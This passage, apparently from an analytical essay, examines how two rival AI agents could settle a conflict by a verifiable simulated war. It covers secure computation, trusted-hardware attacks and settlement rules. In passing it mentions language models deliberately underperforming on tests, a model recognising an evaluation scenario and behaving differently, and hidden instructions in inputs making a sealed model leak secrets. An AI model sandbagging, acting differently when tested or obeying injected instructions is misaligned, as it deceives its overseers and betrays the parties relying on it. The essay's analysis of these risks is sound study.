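Garfinkel warns that zero-knowledge proofs are no more powerful than ordinary ways of demonstrating a claim, and that proving that something does not exist anywhere in a country is much harder than proving that it does. A can prove that it has 150,000 processors by showing them, but to prove that it has no more, it would have to open every building it controls. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but knew nothing about its secret weapons programme.

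Large reserves of computing power leave some traces, such as electricity use, heat and records of chip sales. A stolen password or an undisclosed software flaw leaves almost none, and an agent can store either on a memory card.

Understated ability is similarly hard to catch. Researchers have found that language models can deliberately score below their real ability on tests, sometimes without being told to. A cryptographic proof doesn't help, because the committed model really did give the poor answers. Song explicitly excludes a related case where the model itself decides to reason for less time than it could.

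Resolve, or willingness to fight, may be impossible to prove. Garfinkel doubts that zero-knowledge proofs or similar methods can show a state's resolve. An AI agent might get closer than a government, since it could commit to its own weights and prove that a model with those weights chooses to fight in a given scenario. But the model could recognise the scenario as a test, and its owner could use a different model for the real decision. Fortunately, a settlement rule based only on the chance of winning doesn't depend on what either side would lose by fighting, so the simulation has to account for resolve only where it affects how hard a side would fight.

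### Which errors the simulator can tolerate

Suppose A has 150,000 processors, B has 100,000, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. A's chance is then 0.6, as in the running example. If both sides knew these true figures, they would still accept a verdict based on a false declaration by A within the following limits:

| What fighting costs each side | Verdicts that both would accept | Processors A could declare |
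|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 100,000 to 233,000 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 138,000 to 163,000 |

When both sides would lose a lot by fighting, A could hide a third of its processors or overstate their number by more than half without making a fight worthwhile for either side, so the count doesn't have to be very accurate. When they would lose little, an error of about 8% is enough to make a fight worthwhile for one of them, and inspectors have to examine many more processors.

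If A exaggerates its strength and B believes it, B accepts a smaller share than it should, but there is no fight. If A hides strength, it knows that the verdict is too low. Suppose A has 300,000 processors and declares 150,000. Its real chance of winning is 0.75, so it expects 65 from fighting but has been offered 60. A could correct this by declaring the rest, and it usually has good reason to declare processors, since they remain useful after B has counted them.

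An undisclosed software flaw is much more dangerous. In the earlier example, a serious flaw in A's systems cut A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1, a far larger error than any in the table. A can't prove that its systems have no such flaw, and B can't prove that it hasn't found one. If B has found a flaw, it can prove that, but it will do so only if it expects to be paid for the flaw before A can repair it.

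## Running the simulation without revealing secrets

A and B could give their secrets to a neutral party that runs the simulator, announces the verdict and forgets the rest. If they trust nobody that much, they can use secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without saying how much they have.

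Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if a cheat can do no more harm than if both sides had used an honest neutral party. So each side can still learn whatever it can infer from the verdict and its own input. Either side can also enter false inputs, although the protocol can reject any figure that doesn't match a commitment inspectors have checked.

Organisations already use these methods for simple calculations. In 2017, 114 employers in the Boston area used them to measure the gap between men's and women's pay without handing over their payroll data.

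### Calculating with hidden numbers

Suppose A has 150 thousand processors, B has 100 thousand, and they want to compute the total. They count in thousands, use only the numbers from 0 to 999, and keep only the last three digits of anything larger, so 1,150 becomes 150.

1. A picks a random number, 637, and keeps it. It sends B 513, because 637 + 513 = 1,150.
2. B picks 284 and keeps it. It sends A 816, because 284 + 816 = 1,100.
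3. A adds the two numbers it holds and gets 1,453, which counts as 453. B adds 513 and 284 and gets 797.
4. Both announce their sums. Together they make 1,250, which counts as 250.

This is additive secret sharing. Until the last step, B had seen only the number 513, which was equally likely whatever A's real figure was. B can now subtract its own 100 from the total to find A's 150. In a real simulation, A and B would keep every intermediate result split into shares and reveal only the verdict.

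Multiplication is harder because each side's shares have to be multiplied by the other's. The usual solution is for A and B to obtain, in advance, shares of two random numbers and of their product, without either side knowing any of the three. They subtract the random numbers from the real ones and reveal only the differences, which also look random. Each side then uses the differences to turn its share of the prepared product into a share of the real one. Every multiplication needs new random numbers and another exchange of messages. Any simulation that runs on a computer can be built from additions and multiplications like these.

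Yao's own method, the garbled circuit, needs fewer exchanges. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Secure Computation with Garbled Circuits*, describe it as follows:

1. A and B write the simulator as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one.
2. A chooses two random labels for every wire, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels, then shuffles the four results.
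3. A sends B these tables, along with the labels for A's own inputs. B can't tell which bits the labels stand for.
4. B gets the labels for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which B receives one of two labels and A doesn't learn which.
5. B can decrypt exactly one entry in each table. It works through the circuit gate by gate until it reaches the verdict.

### When one side cheats

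These basic versions are safe only if both sides are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. Cryptographers call a party malicious if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, and rival agents should expect this of each other.

If A builds the garbled circuit, it could make the circuit output B's secrets instead of the verdict. A could also learn a single bit of B's input, such as whether B has found a flaw in A's software, by supplying a useless label for the case where that bit is 1. If B then reports that the computation failed, A knows that B has found a flaw.

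One defence is to have A prepare many copies of the circuit. Suppose it prepares 40. B picks 20 at random and makes A reveal how it built them, then runs the other 20 and takes the most common answer. To control that answer, A needs at least 11 faulty copies, none of which B picks for inspection, and the chance of this is about 1 in 14,000. B also needs proof that A has entered the same inputs in every copy, since A could otherwise learn extra information by varying them. A different approach attaches a secret check value to every bit, so that B notices if A departs from the protocol.

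### How much slower it is

In 2011, Huang and colleagues compared two long strings of characters using a circuit in which 1.29 billion gates needed encryption. The comparison took 223 minutes, or about 96,000 of these gates a second, while one core of an ordinary processor performs billions of operations a second. The method was secure only against semi-honest parties.

Even that speed is enough for a small simulator. Comparing two forces under Lanchester's square law takes roughly 10,000 gates, so 40 copies would take about four seconds. But a simulation that keeps one processor core busy for a day involves more than 200 trillion operations. Even if each operation needed only one gate, the 2011 system would take about 85 years, and a system a thousand times faster would take a month.

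Neural networks are also slow to run under secure computation. BumbleBee, a two-party system presented in 2025, took minutes on ordinary processors to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. A graphics processor running the same model normally produces dozens of tokens a second. In 2021, Garfinkel named inefficiency as the main limitation of computing on confidential data, and it still is for large models. BumbleBee also assumes semi-honest parties.

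A and B can save a lot of time by computing as much as possible separately. Huang and colleagues point out that a party doesn't need the protocol for computations that depend only on its own secrets. A could therefore simulate how its own forces perform and enter only a summary, with a proof that the summary is correct. This doesn't help with the parts of a fight where the two sides react to each other.

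### The side that sees the verdict first can quit

In a two-party protocol, one side usually learns the result before the other. If A sees a verdict of 0.5 when it expected 0.7, it can disconnect and blame a technical fault. A then knows something about B's strength, and B knows only that A has quit.

In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that two parties who may quit can't toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages, however many they send. This matters if A and B want to run a simulated war once and give the whole stake to the winner, because the side that sees it is losing can stop before the other side learns the outcome.

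Cleve's proof doesn't cover every kind of calculation, and Huang and colleagues describe several partial remedies:

- **Gradual release.** The two sides reveal the verdict a little at a time, so that if one quits, both need about the same amount of computation to work out the rest. But A has 150,000 processors to B's 100,000, so it would finish in two thirds of the time.
- **A hidden round.** The protocol runs for many rounds, and the real verdict appears in one that neither side can identify. A side that quits early doesn't know whether it has the real verdict. Such a protocol can limit the chance of an unfair result to, say, 1 in 20, provided that there are few enough possible inputs or verdicts. A verdict rounded to the nearest tenth has only 11 possible values.
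- **A third party.** If A and B bring in a neutral party C and at most one of the three cheats, they can share the inputs so that any two can finish without the third. C sees no secrets unless it joins forces with A or B.

Some protocols are fair when each party wants most to learn the correct result and, second to that, to keep the other from learning it. A and B may not have these preferences, since a side that expects a bad verdict might prefer that nobody get one. If they sign a settlement beforehand, it can include a penalty for quitting.

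Adding a third party, C, is probably the best remedy for A and B. They need to trust C much less than they would need to trust a neutral party that ran the whole simulation, because C cannot read the inputs or change the verdict on its own.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is much faster. It is a chip that runs a program in isolation and encrypts the program's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. A and B would each check that the attestation matches the simulator they agreed on, then send their inputs in a form that only that program can decrypt. The program runs at close to normal speed, so the simulator can be a large neural network.

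Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, which could sign false attestations. They also have to trust whoever has the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that work by placing a device between the processor and its memory:

| Attack | Approximate cost of equipment | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | got around the memory protection on Intel and AMD server chips |
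| WireTap | under $1,000 | extracted an attestation key from an Intel chip |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | extended such attacks to newer Intel and AMD systems with newer memory |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these chips encrypt memory. The same value in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and work out the attestation key. An owner with that key can run any program and certify that it is the agreed simulator. Intel and AMD say their chips are not designed to resist attackers with physical access.

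The worst case for B is therefore a machine in A's possession, because A can take as long as it likes and use equipment that would be too conspicuous in a shared data centre. $1,000 is little to spend on a secret that could decide a war.

The owner can also cheat without breaking the chip. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the company that hosts an AI agent as the main adversary, because it can replace the model, change its inputs or show only the results it likes. The paper's system lets outsiders check that a result came from the declared agent, but can't stop the host from withholding or delaying it. If A is the host, it could secretly rerun a simulated war and report only the result that suits it best. A and B can prevent this by jointly choosing the simulation's random numbers beforehand.

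It would be safer to keep the machine at a neutral site that both sides guard, and to destroy it afterwards. They could also split the secrets among three machines with chips from different makers, so that an attacker would have to break into at least two.

### A sealed AI model as the neutral party

Some inputs are hard to turn into numbers. B may want the simulator to read its battle plans or judge whether A could repair a flaw in time. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025) that a capable AI model could act as the trusted party for such tasks. The model would keep no memory of earlier inputs, and strict rules would control what information could leave its environment.

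This makes complicated simulations practical, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with trust in a model's behaviour. B's battle plans could contain hidden instructions telling the model to reveal A's secrets. A and B can limit the damage by allowing only a few outputs. A verdict with 11 possible values can carry at most about 3.5 bits, which is far too little to describe A's defences. It could still reveal the answer to a question such as whether A has noticed a particular flaw. A and B would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the model before or after it entered the sealed environment.

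*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to inventors. An inventor has to explain an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the explanation can use the idea without paying. In the proposal, AI agents for both sides run inside trusted hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the agents either agree on a payment or end without a deal, and without a deal the investor never learns the idea. Limits on what the agents can spend or accept reduce the harm from their mistakes. If an idea is too valuable for the hardware to protect fully, the inventor can still gain by revealing part of it.

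B could bargain with its knowledge of the software flaw in the same way. Its agent would demonstrate the flaw to A's agent inside the sealed environment, and B would get a larger share before A could repair it. If the agents failed to agree, A's agent would forget the details. But B should reveal only as much as the hardware can protect, and the 2025 attacks suggest that this is very little if A has the machine.

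### What the cryptographic results of 2026 change

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Secure multiparty computation doesn't depend on this hypothesis. It needs attacks to be impractical, and an attack that takes less than exponential time can still take far too long.

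The refutation did lead to new attacks on elliptic curves, which many oblivious transfer protocols rely on. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item in Slovak, gives the running time of one such attack on a curve with b-bit numbers as

2^O(b / (log b)^¼).

For P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit numbers, the expression in brackets is about 152 if the logarithm is in base 2. The O hides an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, the attack would take about 2¹⁵² steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the best older method. The attack would be faster only if the constant were below about 0.84. Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Was ECDSA really broken?"), analyzed a related algorithm and found that one of its steps alone would take far longer on P-256 than the older method, though faster variants may exist.

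On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. They didn't name the systems affected. Experts disagree about what this means:

- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms that the agencies flagged that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.
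- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier guidance already recommended the same alternatives.
- Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, later heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. To cryptographers, this can mean only that it is weaker than expected.

A and B should avoid 256-bit curves anyway, because either side could record the protocol's messages now and decrypt them years later. Intel's attestations are also a concern because they commonly use signatures based on P-256, and anyone who could forge those signatures could fake an attestation without attacking the chip.

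The main alternative is cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reviews a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the current standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical by a wide margin. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for using these lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remains confident in its lattice-based standards. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) points out that NIST's statement seems to cover only the published research and not the private disclosures.

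AI companies made these discoveries, so one of the rival AI agents might have made a similar one and kept it secret. If B insists on a particular kind of encryption, A can't rule out that B knows how to break it.

Secret sharing among three parties avoids most of this risk. If no two of them work together, the shares reveal nothing however much computing power an attacker has. The three still need private channels, but they can encrypt their messages with long random keys that they exchange in person and use only once.

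### What the verdict gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals the verdict. If A expected certain victory and the verdict is 0.5, A learns that B has a hidden advantage, as in the earlier case of the software flaw.

An exact verdict can reveal much more. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning is its share of all the processors. If A has 150,000 processors and the verdict gives A a 0.6 chance of winning, A can work out that the total is 250,000 and that B has 100,000.

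Rounding the verdict hides some of this. In the running example, both sides would accept an error of up to 0.1, so the simulator could round to the nearest 0.2. When fighting would cost each side less, it has to round more finely:

| What fighting costs each side | Coarsest safe rounding | What a verdict of 0.6 tells A about B's processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearest 0.2 | between 64,000 and 150,000 |
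| 2 | nearest 0.04 | between 92,000 and 109,000 |

Rounding also gives each side a stronger reason to exaggerate when the true figure is near a boundary. With rounding to the nearest 0.2, A gets 40 if the true chance is 0.49 and 60 if it is 0.51.

The simulator could add a random error instead. Suppose a hidden weapon would lower A's chance from 0.6 to 0.5, and the error is equally likely to be anything up to 0.1 in either direction. The verdict then falls between 0.5 and 0.7 without the weapon, and between 0.4 and 0.6 with it. Half the time, the verdict is between 0.5 and 0.6, and A learns nothing about the weapon. Otherwise, A learns whether the weapon exists. The simulator must add the error only once, because A could average 100 verdicts with separate errors and find the true figure to within about 0.01.

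Neither method can hide a very powerful weapon. If a flaw cuts A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1, any error large enough to hide the flaw would also make one side prefer to fight.

Running a simulated war once and announcing only the winner reveals less. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has found such a flaw. An exact verdict of 0.1 would make A certain of it, but a single simulated defeat raises A's estimate only to 69%, because A would sometimes lose even without the flaw. For the weaker weapon, a defeat raises A's estimate only from 50% to 56%. However, Cleve proved that two parties can't fairly make this kind of random choice by themselves, so A and B would need a third party's help.

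## Turning the forecast into a settlement

A and B need a rule to turn a verdict of 0.6 into a settlement. If they divide the stake of 100 by expected share, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If they draw lots, A gets all 100 with probability 0.6, and otherwise B does. Over many similar disputes, each side would get about the same total under either rule, but A and B may have only one.

### Splitting the stake or drawing lots

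Suppose each agent's utility, meaning how much it values what it gets, is the square root of its share. The whole stake is then worth √100 = 10 to A, and the lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A sure 36 is also worth 6, so A values the lottery the same as a sure 36. B values it the same as a sure 16. Both would much prefer the 60–40 split, and any sure share for A between 36 and 84 would be better for both than the lottery. A real fight is also a gamble, and Fearon points out that cautious rivals would prefer some deals to fighting even if fighting wasted nothing.

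A lottery is better than a split for agents that gain from risk. If A and B each need at least 70 units to do anything useful, a 60–40 split is useless to both, while a lottery gives one of them enough.

Such agents may find no split that both prefer to fighting. Suppose that utility is the square of an agent's share, and that fighting destroys 20 of the stake but does no other harm. A would value the fight as much as a certain 62, and B as much as a certain 51. Together that is 113, more than the 100 available to split. But both would rather draw lots for 100 than fight for 80. Fearon doubts that many leaders have liked risk this much, and compares leaders who do to compulsive gamblers. This preference could be more common among AI agents, because a developer can easily give an agent an all-or-nothing target.

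### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some stakes, such as control of a single system, have to go to one side. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but that would have broken too many conventions to work in practice. Payments can also help, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. Fearon concludes that when states fail to find such arrangements, it is usually because of domestic politics rather than the stake itself.

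Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that an indivisible stake never explains a war by itself. Fighting gives each side some chance of winning the stake but also causes destruction, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. The argument applies even to sacred places, which some scholars Powell mentions think rivals see as impossible to share.

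According to Powell, the parties don't settle by a draw because the loser may not accept the result. He compares it to binding arbitration, which saves the parties a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The loser of the draw would get nothing, while A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so whichever side lost would fight unless the draw were binding.

Powell's argument is convincing and a good reason to avoid lotteries when there is an alternative. A 60–40 split leaves each side 10 better off than fighting, so neither has an immediate reason to reject it. If the stake is indivisible, the two sides can get the same payoffs by having A take all of it and give B something else worth 40. Lotteries are for cases where A has nothing suitable to give, or where both sides gain from risk.

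### A draw that neither side can rig

A and B can draw lots by the same method that they could use to generate random numbers for training a joint simulator:

1. Each secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 99 at random.
2. Each sends the other a commitment to its number, such as a hash.
3. Once both have received the commitments, they reveal their numbers and check them.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins if the result is between 0 and 59.

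If A picked 71 and B picked 58, the total is 129, the result is 29, and A wins. As long as one side picks at random, all 100 results are equally likely, whatever the other side does.

The side that reveals second can still quit when it sees that it has lost, as in other two-party protocols. A and B could agree that a side loses if it doesn't reveal its number by a deadline, but a side could then lose the whole stake because of a real technical fault. Alternatively, each side could split its number between its rival and a third party, who could combine their shares to recover it if that side didn't reveal it.

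### Merging the two agents' goals

In the values handshake, A and B replace themselves with a single agent that pursues both their goals. The LessWrong page *Values handshakes* quotes Scott Alexander, who prefers this to a treaty that divides the universe because the merged agent can use each resource for the goal it suits best and can face any third party as one agent.

A merged agent built in the obvious way, to maximise 0.6 times A's utility plus 0.4 times B's, gives A everything if both value the stake in proportion to their share. Each unit it moves from B to A adds 0.6 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.4. B expects 30 from fighting, so it refuses to merge.

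With square-root utilities, each extra unit is worth less to a side that already has a lot. The merged agent then divides the stake in the ratio

(0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25,

which gives A about 69 and B about 31. It would give exactly 60 and 40 if utilities were logarithmic, so that every doubling of a side's share added the same amount. The weights alone therefore don't determine the division.

The scale also matters, because utility has no natural unit. If B reports its utility in units half as large, all of its numbers double. The merged agent then maximises 0.6√x + 0.8√(100 − x), where x is A's share, and A gets 36 instead of 69, even though B's preferences haven't changed. A and B can prevent this by setting each side's utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole stake. They should then choose the weights that produce their agreed division. For a 60–40 split with square-root utilities, the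 weights are about 0.55 and 0.45.

If A's and B's utilities are both proportional to their shares, no weights will make the merged agent prefer to split what they are dividing. With unequal weights it gives everything to one side, and with equal weights it is indifferent between all divisions. A and B would have to write the split into its program, or draw lots to decide which goal it pursues.

Weighted sums are still useful when the two sides value different things. Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between distant civilisations, argues that collaborators get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose the stake is two deposits, one worth 70 to A and 30 to B, and the other worth 30 to A and 70 to B. If each deposit is split 60–40 in A's favour, A gets a total value of 60 and B gets 40. A merged agent that gives A's utility a weight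 of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 would assign the first deposit to A and the second to B, so each would get 70.

### Who gets the 20 that they save

By not fighting, A and B save 20 between them. In the running example they can simply share it equally, but the choice of rule matters more if fighting would cost A 5 and B 15:

| Rule | Division if fighting costs each side 10 | Division if it costs A 5 and B 15 |
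|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Equal split of the savings | 60–40 | 65–35 |
| Nash bargaining | 60–40 | 65–35 |
| A makes one final demand | 70–30 | 75–25 |

Under the expected-share rule, each side keeps what fighting would have cost it, so B keeps 15 of the savings and A keeps 5. An equal split favours the side with the lower cost of fighting. It also gives both sides a reason to understate their costs, so the expected-share rule, which ignores costs, is probably safer.

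Nash bargaining picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, measured in utility. Here it gives an equal split because each side's utility is proportional to its gain. If B's utility were the square root of its gain, B would get only about 6.7 of the 20, because Nash bargaining gives less to the more risk-averse side. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible utility gain, would give B about 7.6.

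That small difference could start a fight. If A commits to the Nash figure and demands 13.3 while B commits to the other figure and demands 7.6, their demands exceed the savings by about 1. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda warns that single take-it-or-leave-it commitments fail this way when agents use different solutions or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently. It suggests committing to a more flexible procedure, such as alternating offers. A and B could also choose one solution before they see the verdict.

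### Verdicts with more than two outcomes

Fights don't always have a winner. Suppose that the simulator returns this verdict, and that fighting still costs each side 10:

| Outcome | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.45 | 100 | 0 |
| B wins | 0.25 | 0 | 100 |
| Stalemate | 0.2 | 40 | 40 |
| Mutual ruin | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each agent a share of the stake equal to its chance of winning would assign only 70 of the 100. A and B should instead start from what each expects to get by fighting. A expects 0.45 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 10 = 43, and B expects 23. That leaves 34 of the 100 to share. Splitting it equally adds 17 to each, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

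If the agents prefer a lottery, it can't include every forecast outcome, because acting out mutual ruin would destroy the stake. They could split the probability of stalemate and ruin equally between the two sides, which again gives A a 0.6 chance of winning.

The shares are closer together when the loser of a fight keeps part of the stake. If the loser could keep 20 in the running example, A's expected share would fall from 60 to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56.

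Ruin can also be much worse than losing the stake. If it destroyed the agents themselves, and each counted that as a loss of 200, their war payoffs in the table above would fall to 23 and 3. They would then have a gain of 74 to share from settling. A deal would be easier to find, but its terms would depend more on the settlement rule than on the forecast.

### Paying for power encourages arming

If a side's share depends on how well it would do in a fight, it can gain by arming even if nobody fights. This is a serious objection to settling by simulation, because the two sides could waste as much on arming as they save by not fighting.

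Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, model two equal sides that choose how much to spend on arms, then fight or settle. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the arms. In a settlement, arms may count fully, partly or not at all, and the rest of the stake is split equally. If the stake is 100 and a fight would destroy 20 of it, the results are:

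| How they resolve the dispute | Weight given to arms | Each side spends on arms | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | – | 20 | 20 |
| Split by chance of winning | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
| Lowest weight that keeps the peace | 0.2 | 5 | 45 |

Under the expected-share rule, the two sides arm more than they would for a real fight, because they are competing for an undamaged stake. Each side stops at 25 units of arms, where one more unit would gain it only one more unit of the stake. Both are still better off than if they had fought, but the extra arms use up 10 of the 20 units they saved by not fighting.

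Ignoring arms completely would be ideal, since each side would keep 50. But if neither side were armed, one could buy a few weapons, start a fight and take the remaining 80. Equal shares without arms are stable in this model only if a fight would destroy at least half of the stake. Otherwise arms need some weight, though often not much. In the original running example, a weight of 0.2 would give A

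0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52,

which is still more than the 50 it expects from fighting. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, finds a similar limit when two states choose their arms repeatedly. They can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only as far as what he calls a "war constraint" allows.

Other models also favour rules that give little weight to what each side would get by fighting. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos find in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* that two equal sides both do best under equal sacrifice, where each side gives up the same amount compared with the best deal it could have hoped for. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) add trade, which a war would stop, in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*. In their model, two equal sides preparing for war each spend half of their resources on arms. The sides spend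 less under equal sacrifice, Nash bargaining or an equal split of the savings, and if trade is valuable enough, equal sacrifice leads to no arming at all. The model covers only one period, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that war may become attractive over a longer time if victory removes the need to arm again.

Powell describes how that could happen. Suppose A and B settle 60–40, but each must then spend 4 a year on arms for ten years to deter the other. After spending 40 on arms, A keeps only 20 from peace, compared with 50 from a fight that would end the rivalry for good.

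### Secret arming

The results are different when neither side can see how much the other has armed. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies two sides that secretly decide whether to arm, then try to negotiate. Direct talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, but they also make arming less risky, so more sides arm. Unless arms are very cheap or very expensive, the overall chance of war goes up. A mediator that keeps each side's reports confidential reduces both arming and war.

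The earlier two-type case, in which a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, gives an idea of why:

| Procedure | Strong side's average | Weak side's average | Gain from being strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Proven strength, split by chance of winning | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Best arbitration without proof | 55 | 40 | 15 |

If a side could become strong by spending 20, it would do so under either of the first two procedures but not under arbitration. Perfect verification followed by a proportional split prevents every fight in this example, but it gives each side the same incentive to arm as fighting does. The procedure that prevents the most fights today may therefore not be the best one for A and B to announce in advance.

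### How A and B could discourage arming

The agents could base the verdict on the forces each side had at an earlier date, so that buying more forces later would not improve a side's settlement. But a side will refuse the verdict if those purchases have made fighting worth more to it than settling. If A has since raised its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, it expects 60 from fighting and will still accept a settlement of 60. If its chance is now above 0.7, it will refuse.

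The agents could also simulate the arms race and divide the stake according to the predicted result, without building any weapons. Two equal sides would then split the stake equally and save everything they would have spent. But they would be unarmed, so either could gain by arming secretly and attacking, unless a fight would destroy at least half of the stake or inspectors could spot new weapons in time.

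A third option is to secure part of the stake so that neither side can contest it. In the model by Garfinkel and colleagues, securing half of the stake halves spending on arms. They cite France and Germany, whose forces repeatedly confronted each other across their border before the First World War. The two countries now share institutions and an open border. But each side tends to invest too little in such institutions, because it funds its own contribution in full and gets only half of the benefit.

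### Threats that only do harm

An agent can also raise its share by preparing to hurt its rival. Suppose B builds a device that destroys the whole stake if B loses a fight. The device leaves B's war payoff at 30 but lowers A's from 50 to −10, because A would gain nothing by winning. Fighting would now waste 80, and splitting the savings equally would give A 30 and B 70. B's share would be 30 higher than without the device.

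The post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes a way to avoid this. The simulator should assume that if talks fail, each side does what is best for itself, and should ignore actions that a side would choose only to extract concessions. B gains nothing by destroying the stake after losing, so the simulator would leave the device out and return 0.6 as before.

A and B can safely ignore the device even if B has bound itself to use it, making the threat real. At 60–40, B gets 10 more than it expects from fighting, with or without the device, and A gets far more than −10. In general, a settlement rule can disregard anything that lowers one side's war payoff without raising the other's, because it gives neither side a new reason to fight, but the rule does have to count weapons that would help B win.

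B could still commit to fighting unless it gets 70. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. A adopts an extra goal that it doesn't really care about, and makes threats against that goal slightly easier to carry out than threats against its real ones. B then has reason to threaten the surrogate, and if B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it values. A still faces B's demand, though, because it must be as willing to give in as before, or B will go back to threatening what A really values. B must also believe that the new goal is genuine, and A may struggle to convince it if nobody can easily read A's goals.

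## When one side rejects the result

Suppose the simulator gives A a 0.6 chance of winning, so B is due 40, but B still puts its own chance at 0.55. B expects 55 − 10 = 45 from fighting, so it refuses. A accepts the simulator's estimate and expects 50 from fighting, so it would give B up to 50 to avoid a fight. Both sides would therefore still prefer a split that gives B between 45 and 50 to fighting.

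| B's belief in B | What B needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 40 or less | B accepts the verdict |
| 0.55 | 45 | B refuses, but a share of 45 to 50 would work |
| 0.6 | 50 | exactly one deal |
| 0.65 | 55 | no deal |

The last row breaks the tolerance rule, because the two sides' beliefs add up to 1.25.

If A raises its offer whenever B refuses, B has a reason to refuse regardless of what it believes. Suppose that after a refusal they settle on 47.5 for B, the middle of the remaining range. If B privately accepts the verdict but claims to believe 0.55, it gains 7.5. It will stop bluffing only if a refusal sometimes leads to a fight, which is worth 30 to it. Since a fight would leave B 17.5 worse off than the new deal, the chance that a refusal leads to one must be at least 7.5 / 17.5, or 43%. That is a high risk to accept to allow for honest objections, so A should try to find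 out why B refused before it offers more.

### Three reasons for refusing

B may know something that the simulator didn't take into account, such as a software flaw that B kept secret. It may have a different prior, or set of starting assumptions. Or it may be acting in bad faith, hoping to get more by complaining about a verdict it believes. (A change in the balance of power since the simulation can also cause a refusal, but that is a separate problem.)

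| Cause | B's objection | Effect of a rerun with B's evidence | Would B bet on its estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | a fact is missing from the inputs | the verdict moves towards B's estimate | yes |
| Different prior | an assumption is wrong, as B said before the run | little change unless the assumption changes | yes |
| Bad faith | appears only after the verdict, and may keep changing | little change | only if the bet is small |

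A and B can make these signs clearer by writing down their own estimates and objections to the model before the run, then exchanging hashes of what they wrote. If B wrote down 0.4 and now claims 0.55, it has to explain what changed. But a careful bluffer would write down a high estimate every time.

Bets are harder to fake. Suppose A offers B an even bet on a staged contest that both think resembles the real fight. For each unit it stakes, B expects to gain 0.1 if it believes its chance of winning is 0.55, and to lose 0.2 if it believes its chance is 0.4. But a bluffer would accept an expected loss of 0.2 on a one-unit stake to gain 7.5, so the stake would have to be at least 37.5 units to deter it, which is nearly B's whole share.

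### When a verdict should change the loser's mind

If the simulator is accurate and has already used everything B knows, B should simply adopt the verdict. If B has its own separate evidence, it should combine the two estimates and give more weight to the more reliable one. With a weight of w on the simulator, B's new estimate is

0.55 − 0.15w.

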